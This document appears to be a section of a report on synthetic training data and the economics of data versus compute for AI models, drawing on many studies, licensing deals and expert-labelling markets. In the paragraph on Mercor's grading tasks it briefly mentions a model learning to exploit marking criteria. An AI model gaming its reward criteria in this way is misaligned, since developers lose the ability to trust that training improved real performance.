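The number of synthetic examples needed to replace a real one depends heavily on the task. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that adding real images equal to four times the original training set helped as much as adding generated images equal to more than ten times that set, or over 2.5 generated images per real image. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) replaced real embryo images with an equal number of synthetic ones, and every model's accuracy fell significantly once more than 60% of the images were synthetic.

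### How researchers measure variety

One explanation for such gaps is that generated examples are too alike. To measure this, researchers usually have a model convert each picture or text into a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. *Coverage* is the share of real items that have at least one synthetic item nearby. *Density* measures how many synthetic items lie near the real ones. High density with low coverage means the generator keeps producing a few typical cases.

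For text, researchers often use the average similarity between pairs of answers. They can also sort the answers by idea and calculate an effective number of ideas:

Effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i. Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2. If one idea appears in 90% of the answers and ten others appear in 1% each, the effective number is only 1.7.

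None of these measures is sensitive to rare cases. If 20 out of 1,000 real photographs of dogs show a dog in snow, a generator that never draws snow can still reach 98% coverage. The measures also don't show whether the variety is useful or the content is correct. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the variety of a category's generated pictures had almost no relation to how much a classifier improved when trained on more of them. How reliably the pictures showed the right object mattered more.

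### Generated images at scale

Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on generated pictures of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on real photographs. They tried 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance strength, which controls how closely the generator follows its prompt. Stronger guidance made objects easier to recognise but the pictures less varied. Between 125,000 and 4 million training images, the classifiers' loss fell as a power law in the number of images, but even with the best settings it fell clearly more slowly for synthetic images than for real ones. Generated pictures scaled better than photographs for some categories, but the classifiers hardly improved on others because the generator could not draw the object.

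The gap was smaller for models like CLIP trained on captioned images. In another experiment, each caption had both a real and a generated picture, and one was chosen at random at each training step, so the number of steps stayed the same. The table gives average accuracy on 15 tests.

| Captions | Synthetic images | Real images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
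| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

The benefit of adding synthetic images shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.4, but extra real data also helps less at larger scales. Based on interpolation between the results for real images, adding synthetic images helped as much as increasing the real data about 1.8-fold at 1 million captions, and 1.4- to 1.5-fold from 2 million to 128 million. These gains are close to the 1.8-fold gain from rewriting scarce web text. The same caution applies, because Stable Diffusion had been trained on far more images than most of these models.

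### Newer generators

Better generators might be expected to close the gap. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found that it had widened. They used 13 openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025 to draw equal-sized training sets covering 200 ImageNet categories. When the prompt was only the category's name, classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to do worse on real photographs. The same happened when they trained models to locate objects within a picture, scored from 0 to 100:

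| Source of training images | Released | Score on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 6.5 |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 3.1 |

Newer generators follow prompts more accurately and draw more attractive pictures, but they produce a narrower range of scenes from a short prompt. A classifier trained on real photographs recognised the generated pictures fairly well, so most individual pictures were realistic enough, but the set as a whole covered too narrow a range of scenes. *GenSyn10* (2026) also found low coverage with three generators from late 2025, whose pictures captured only about 26% of the variety in a standard set of small photographs.

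Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real photograph in detail, then used the descriptions as prompts for image generators. Coverage and accuracy rose, especially for generators that had done badly when prompted with category names. But fine texture hardly improved, and the method requires the real photographs that the synthetic images are supposed to replace.

In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) train an image classifier on generated pictures. Whenever its accuracy on a small set of real photographs stops rising, they steer the generator towards pictures that the classifier labels with low confidence. A picture that it rates as equally likely to be a wolf or a husky is more useful than one it labels with 99% confidence. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, this method beat earlier synthetic-only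 methods with an eighth as many generated images. It removes redundant pictures, but it can't supply an object that the generator is unable to draw.

A better generator sometimes produces better training data. In *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026), training on images from Nano Banana Pro led to a test score of 58.1, compared with 57.1 for images from Qwen-Image. The difference is small, but its direction makes sense for scientific problems, where a correct diagram probably matters more than varied scenes.

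### Rare facts and unfamiliar settings

Wang and colleagues, whose model of synthetic data leaves out everything beyond a certain rarity, work out when a learner starts to pick up the missing facts. Suppose the i-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^β, and the generator knows only the k most common. It takes roughly k^β real examples before the rarer facts begin to appear. If only a share π of the training data is real, the total needed is:

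Total examples ≈ k^β / π

One experiment tested the formula on pictures in 100 categories, with β = 2, k = 70 and one real picture in 16. The formula predicts that learning will slow after about 4,900 examples, once the model knows the common categories, and speed up again after about 78,400. The measured accuracy followed this pattern. But the "synthetic" pictures were distorted photographs, with the 30 rarest categories deliberately removed. The experiment therefore supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that generators leave out rare cases so sharply.

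Since a sixteenth of 78,400 is 4,900, synthetic data of this kind saves no real data on rare facts and adds compute.

The obvious remedy is to find more real examples of the rare cases. Wang and colleagues propose a score for judging, without retraining the model, which parts of a mixed dataset are most valuable, but it is not yet reliable. On mathematical reasoning, its correlation with the performance of models trained on each part ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across four language models.

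Rare settings matter as well as rare facts. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use tools, repair software and operate websites. According to their fitted exponents, doubling the number of distinct worlds, such as code repositories or apps, removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss. Doubling the tasks removes about a sixth, and doubling the attempts at the same tasks removes only 7%. Starting the same world from different initial conditions adds very little.

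They also measured how much synthetic data they could add before performance began to collapse. The limit was about 9.4 synthetic environments per real environment, 3.4 synthetic tasks per real task, or 1.4 synthetic attempts per real attempt. They link this order to how firmly something outside the model determines whether each type of data is correct. Synthetic data can therefore provide much of the most useful variety in this field, though these limits come from particular generation methods and may not hold for others.

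### Similar answers from different models

Using several generators may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

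*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme. But two answers to the same request can express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and still score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The share is two to three times as high among all pairs of answers to the same request, so some excess similarity remains.

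Without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that similarity is peculiar to models. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but set the responses aside because it suspected that language models had written most of them.

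Changing the prompt recovers some variety. When the prompt told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one similarity-based measure of variety more than tripled. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Much of the apparent gain may therefore be new wording for familiar ideas, and a developer who checked only the similarity scores would overestimate the gain in variety.

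### Errors inherited from the generator

Generated pictures can also be wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew the wrong number or put them in the wrong place. Geng and colleagues tested how much such errors mattered by adding noise to real photographs and having Stable Diffusion remove it. Even slight changes lowered accuracy on aircraft, while on ImageNet's broader categories only strong changes had much effect. Heavily altered photographs that still had the engines in the right places made better training data than pictures generated from scratch, so wrong content does harm as well as visual flaws.

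Some of the flaws come from the way image generators compress pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and restored real photographs with the component that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for a classifier limited to fine detail it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. The component in the newer Flux generator did about the same damage.

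Filtering is the usual remedy, and it consistently improved accuracy in *Scientific Image Synthesis*. But real images still worked better after Geng and colleagues had discarded the 70% of generated images that matched their labels least well. Their filter scored how well each image matched its label overall, which probably isn't precise enough to detect a misplaced engine.

### Simulated people

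Developers also use models in place of people to rate answers, respond to surveys or simulate users. Suppose 60% of people prefer one policy and 40% another. A model that gives the most likely answer for each simulated respondent may choose the first policy every time, so the survey would show complete agreement. Drawing answers at random in a 60:40 ratio would correct the totals, but the developer would need data from real people to learn that ratio, and the simulated answers still wouldn't show which people prefer which policy.

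Jiang and colleagues found evidence of a related problem in models that rate answers. They collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with scores from language models, including some built for rating. The models' scores matched the average human rating less well both when people disagreed and when they considered the answers about equally good. A developer who trains a model on such scores may teach it to prefer one acceptable answer over others that people like just as much.

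As a remedy, they favour modelling disagreement directly, using many ratings of each answer instead of the three or so typical of existing datasets. That would require more data from people, which implies that simulated raters are not yet an adequate replacement.

### When real data are the worse teacher

Records of what people do can also mislead. Suppose an online shop lists item A first, where every visitor sees it, and item B fifth, where only half do. If 10% of the people who see A click on it and 15% of those who see B do, 100 visitors produce on average 10 clicks on A and 7.5 on B. A model trained on the clicks would rank A higher even though B is more attractive, and more of the same data would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

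In *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this bias. They used records of 1.2 billion interactions from an online marketplace to work out which items tended to interest the same people. They turned these links into a network and generated artificial shopping histories by moving at random from item to item, favouring strong links. These random moves ignore where an item appeared on a page, so the histories don't reproduce the advantage of being listed first.

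They then trained four standard recommendation models on either real or artificial histories and tested them on real ones. Training on artificial histories gave better results for all four models and raised recall at 100 by 130% for one of them, SASRec. Recall at 100 is the share of the items a user went on to choose that appear in the model's top 100 suggestions.

When Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on the designed data, loss fell predictably as training continued. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 13 times as many tokens of shopping histories, according to the law they fitted. They contrast these results with PLUM, an earlier project in which a model with 3 billion parameters did not consistently beat one with 900 million.

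The evidence that designed data make better training material is stronger than the evidence that they scale better. The researchers did not run the same scaling experiment on the real logs, and they measured scaling on more designed data rather than on real shoppers. They also describe PLUM's data as raw user records in one place and synthetic in another. Training repeated each part of the designed data six or seven times, so the curves don't show how much new data would help. The artificial histories still depend on real shoppers and may keep the advantage that popular items have in the original records.

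Real data can also be a poor match for the test. Fan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on enough generated pictures could beat those trained on ImageNet photographs when the test consisted of sketches and other artistic images. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report the same advantage, of up to 15%. A generator trained on drawings as well as photographs can help with such tests, for which a large collection of photographs is poor preparation.

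In such cases, a fair test would compare synthetic data with better-chosen real data. For sketches, the real data would come from the generator's training set. For recommendations, a shop could show some visitors its items in random order, which would remove position bias from their clicks, though the shop would lose some sales. Zhang and colleagues compared their designed data with ordinary logs, so their result doesn't show that the designed data would beat clicks on randomly ordered items.

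## What data and compute cost, and how firms choose between them

Whether a developer should buy more data or more compute depends on how much each lowers the model's loss per dollar. Suppose another $1 million of compute would lower the loss by 0.002, and another $1 million of data would lower it by 0.006. Moving $1 million from compute to data would then lower the loss by about 0.004 without raising the budget. Both inputs have diminishing returns, so each further $1 million moved lowers the loss by less. The developer should stop when the last dollar spent on each input lowers the loss by the same amount.

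### The equal-return rule

If a unique token costs p_U and one operation costs p_C, the budget is:

Budget = p_U × U + p_C × 6ND

As before, U is the number of unique tokens, N the number of parameters and D the total number of tokens, counting repeats. Bryant and Liu apply the rule to their three-error law, in which extra compute can be used for a larger model or for more passes over the data. At the best split, an extra dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is spent on new text, more passes or more parameters.

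The rule also determines how much of the budget should go on data. Adding 1% to the unique tokens costs 1% of data spending and cuts the overfitting error by δ per cent. Adding 1% to the total tokens costs 1% of compute spending and cuts the undertraining error by β per cent. For both to return the same per dollar:

data spending / compute spending = (δ × overfitting error) / (β × undertraining error)

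### A thousandfold rise in the price of data

As an illustration, Bryant and Liu fix the budget at enough to buy about 10^22 FLOP and raise the price of data. They measure that price by the number of operations that cost as much as one token.

| Operations per token | Their label | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Loss | Data share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free data | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
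| 10^10 | Web tokens | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10^12 | Licensed corpora | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| 10^13 | Expert or simulator | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

Expert labels cost 1,000 times as much as web tokens. At the higher price, the developer buys about 1/140 as much data but spends seven times as much on it, and trains a much smaller model for far more epochs.

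The exponents for model size and total tokens come from Chinchilla, but Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants (c = 2,000, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1) so that overfitting would matter for language models of this size, rather than deriving them from an experiment. The result of 1,250 epochs is the least believable, because the law's undertraining term counts repeated tokens as new. In the experiments on repeated text, an ordinary single model usually stopped improving within about 20 epochs.

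The labels also make human text look far too cheap. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, assumes that an hour on an Nvidia H800 chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 and that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of the chip's peak speed. At $2 an hour and 25%, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 operations, so the prices in the table come to about 2 cents, $2 and $22 per million tokens. Recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour to train AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a lawyer can earn $22 in less than four minutes.

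### What human text costs

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to have people write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch. To keep the estimate low, it assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, every training set would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. For eight of ten developers, the text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three of them more than all of it.

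Real writing costs much more than this method suggests. By this method, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

The market price of data can differ from its replacement cost, however. Nobody has to write an existing page again, and copying it costs almost nothing, so its owner might accept very little or hold out for a great deal. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025. In one, the publisher HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 each and split the money equally with their authors.

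The largest payment for books came from a lawsuit settlement, which a judge approved in July 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 per book (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train*, 2026). The payment is for downloading the books from pirate websites, not for the right to train on them. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that downloading them from such websites was not. If other courts agree, a developer may need to buy only one copy of each book.

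The table converts these prices to a common unit, assuming 70,000 words per book and 0.8 words per token.

| Source of text | Price | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a small model | $2 per GPU-hour | $0.06 |
| Typing at the median minimum wage | $3.85 an hour | $1,700 |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 a book | $34,000 |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 a book | $57,000 |
| A lawyer typing without a pause | $400 an hour | $180,000 |

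The machine-generated text costs about a millionth as much per token as the licensed books, so it is worth buying even if each token improves a model very little.

Bulk licences are harder to compare because the parties rarely publish how much text a deal covers. In Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's list, OpenAI agreed to give News Corp more than $250 million in cash and credits over five years, and Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. The image library Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures for 2 to 4 cents each, while video makers received $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage.

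### When text is worth buying

A developer should pay no more for text than the cost of the extra compute needed to do without it. The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of this cost. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known one, would cost about $1.1 billion at the compute price above. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would use 41 trillion tokens. The table shows how much more compute the developer would need to reach the same loss with less text.

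| Fall in available text | Extra compute needed | Cost per million tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| From all to half | $0.3 billion | $14 |
| From half to a third | $0.9 billion | $140 |
| From a third to a quarter | $2.6 billion | $760 |
| From a quarter to a fifth | $10 billion | $4,700 |
| From a fifth to a sixth | $86 billion | $64,000 |

Paying people even the minimum wage to type would make sense only if the developer had less than about a quarter of the ideal amount of text. Paying the HarperCollins price would make sense only at about a sixth. Both thresholds depend on where the data floor lies, which is poorly known. A text collection that improves ten training runs is worth up to ten times as much as one used once. Better use of existing text makes additional text worth less in all of these cases.

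Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, so frontier developers are probably not close to these thresholds. When they pay thousands of dollars for a book or hundreds for an hour of a lawyer's time, they must want something other than more tokens.

### Paying for expert judgement

AI companies often want a way to grade answers. No program can check whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so they have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature. A former journalist whom the article calls Katya joined a project run by Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data. Hundreds of people on the project wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours.

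Such a list is expensive per word, but a model can practise against it many times. Suppose a task takes three hours at $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement Katya saw. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so the customer would pay around $200. The same $200 would pay for more than 5,000 attempts by a model, if each took 68 GPU-seconds as in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's model made only about 25 attempts at each question, which would cost about $1. A developer who pays $200 for a task has good reason to use it for far more than 25 attempts, as long as the model keeps improving and doesn't learn to exploit the marking criteria.

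The market for expert data is growing quickly. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November, as announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

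Mercor has also bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement-learning environments. Some researchers expect such environments to replace part of the human feedback. A developer would then pay once for an environment and after that mostly for compute.

### Private data and the fixed supply

The argument for a limit depends on the supply of human-made data growing slowly. Higher prices can speed up that growth by giving people more reason to release existing data or produce new data.

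Firms can't get enough text for pre-training by paying people to write it. Training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, so a successor to Qwen3 one year later would need about 61 trillion more tokens. At the wage and typing speed Kandpal and Raffel use, writing those tokens would cost about $105 billion and occupy nearly 14 million people full-time for a year.

Existing private text is a larger source. The 2024 estimate of the stock found that the whole web, including private messages and closed platforms, holds about six times as much text as the indexed web. Even if developers could buy all of it, which privacy law and people's objections make very unlikely, a sixfold increase would cover less than two years of growth in training sets. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas quote an estimate that AI models use less than 0.01% of the world's data. But much of the rest may be of little use for training,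 so the percentage is a poor guide to how long it would last.

Private data can do more to fill gaps in what a model knows. Tempus, a health-data company, licensed anonymised patient and genetic records for $200 million over three years. Companies also hold records of how people do their jobs, which are scarce on the public web, but they may prefer to keep this data for their own models. Foody, who runs Mercor, encourages companies to use their data to adapt an open model for themselves, a service Mercor sells.

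Developers can also collect data through their own products. Many services are free or subsidised in exchange for the right to train on what users type. The amount of data grows with the number of users, and part of its cost is running the service. The data can also show whether a model's answer solved the user's problem.

So the premise holds for the volume of text, because buying more could extend the supply by only a few years. It is much weaker for knowledge and skills missing from the public web, because even a small purchase of such data can add something new.

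### Where the compute budget goes

Comparisons of data and compute spending depend on whether compute means only the final training run or all the research behind it. Denain and Wu estimated how much three developers spent on the final runs for their released models.

| Developer | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
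| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for things like experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data. Denain and Wu don't give a separate figure for synthetic data. If rewriting text added 4% to 19% to the cost of final runs, as estimated earlier for Trinity Large, it would have cost OpenAI $20 million to $90 million, less than 2% of its spending on R&D compute. Generating reasoning and attempts at checkable problems could cost much more.

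The News Corp licence costs $50 million or more a year, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 but only 1% of what it spent on R&D compute. Compute spending has grown a lot since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than 500 times its settlement with authors, though this sum presumably spans many years and includes compute for serving customers.

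### How much to spend on training when data run short

Hao and Merrill ask how much a profit-maximising firm should spend on training. Their firm has a monopoly and gets its data free, and customers pay more per token for a better model. They assume that model size and data work only in fixed proportions:

quality = the smaller of aN^α and bD^β

Here a and b measure how efficiently the firm uses parameters and data. If no more than D tokens exist, the second quantity limits quality, and a larger model would be useless. The firm therefore chooses N so that the two are equal. Since α and β are close, N rises roughly in proportion to D. If H is the number of operations that a dollar buys, the best training budget is:

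Training budget = 6ND/H, which is roughly proportional to D²/H

Twice as much data requires a model twice as large, and so four times the compute. Better hardware lowers the budget because the same number of operations costs less. According to Epoch AI's figures, which Hao and Merrill use, hardware efficiency grows 1.37× a year. The formula therefore predicts falling budgets only after data growth slows. With 3% more text a year, the best budget would fall by about 23% annually, but while training sets still grow 2.7-fold a year, it could rise more than fivefold.

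That prediction depends on fixed proportions. Under the Chinchilla law, a firm with no more text can still improve its model by making it larger. Suppose each small reduction in loss is worth a fixed amount of money. The firm then enlarges the model until the next parameter costs as much as it earns:

value of lower loss × αA/N^(α+1) = 6D/H

The best model size N is therefore proportional to H^(1/(1+α)). If α is 0.35, halving the price of compute makes the best model 1.67 times as large but reduces spending by only 16%.

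| Assumption | Compute bought when its price halves | Training spending |
|---|---|---|
| Data fixed, fixed proportions | Unchanged | Falls by half |
| Data fixed, Chinchilla law | 1.67× | Falls by 16% |
| Data plentiful, Hao and Merrill's default demand | Up to 4× | Up to doubles |

If compute can produce useful synthetic data, the situation of a firm short of real data becomes more like the one in the last row, where cheaper compute makes it worth spending more on training.

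Hao and Merrill also conclude that, even with plentiful data, training budgets are growing too fast under their default assumption about demand. But they compare their limit on spending growth, 4.1× a year, with Epoch AI's figure for growth in the number of operations, 5× a year. Allowing for cheaper hardware, spending has grown about 3.6× a year, which is within their limit.

### Who gains bargaining power

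If compute can easily replace data, data owners can't charge much, because a developer can buy more compute instead. By the earlier calculation, losing 10% of the ideal amount of text raises the compute needed by only 0.4%, or about $4.5 million for a $1.1 billion run. The owner of a tenth of the world's usable text could charge no more than that for one run if the text were ordinary. Google's $60 million a year for Reddit posts must therefore pay for something other than ordinary training text, and the deal does include using the posts in search.

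If compute can't replace data, data owners as a group could demand a large part of the developer's profit. But a single owner has little power unless its data are unusual, because the developer can do without any one ordinary collection. Writers would have to bargain together. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* won a 25% share of its AI licensing revenue through their union. Only seven of the 24 deals in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's list paid the people who had created the data.

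He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, argue that the value of good data depends on how capable a model the developer wants. In their theory, a model that solves a share z of all tasks needs this much compute:

C = (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1

Here b is data quality. The table compares free, ordinary data (b = 0.5) with better data (b = 1). The seller of the better data can charge at most the cost of the compute it saves.

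| Share of tasks solved | Compute with ordinary data | Compute with better data | Highest price for better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 9,999 | 99 | 9,900 |

For a weak model, adding compute is cheaper than buying better data, so good data are priced like a commodity. At the frontier, good data become a bottleneck and can be worth far more than the compute used with them. In this theory, enough compute can always replace better data, but the cost of doing so rises without limit. The formula is an assumption that no one has fitted to real models. It also reduces data quality to one number and assumes the developer uses a single source of data throughout pre-training.

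Valuable data can sell for a low price. He et al. argue that developers know more about the value of data than its owners do, because developers can test a sample by training small models on it. Suppose 30 of 100 collections are excellent and each owner has an 80% chance of judging their own correctly. On average, six owners of excellent data will think it is ordinary, so a developer can buy it cheaply. Independent quality tests would help owners ask for more.

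Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe the opposite problem, in which buyers can't judge data without seeing it, but owners don't want to show them data they could copy. The account by He et al. seems more realistic for large developers, provided a small sample is enough for the test.

Suppliers of compute, unlike data owners, benefit if compute can replace data, because a shortage of text then increases demand for chips. If compute and data must be used in fixed proportions, a shortage of text limits how many chips developers can use, and owners of scarce data can claim part of what developers save as hardware gets cheaper.

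Individual contractors who produce expert data have little power, even when their work is valuable. Katya's project stopped without warning two days after she started. Mercor is in a stronger position but depends on a few large customers, which could hire experts directly. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it is looking for more customers and hopes to sell to Chinese developers. This would make Mercor less dependent on any one developer, but developers gain no lasting advantage from expert data that all their competitors can also buy.
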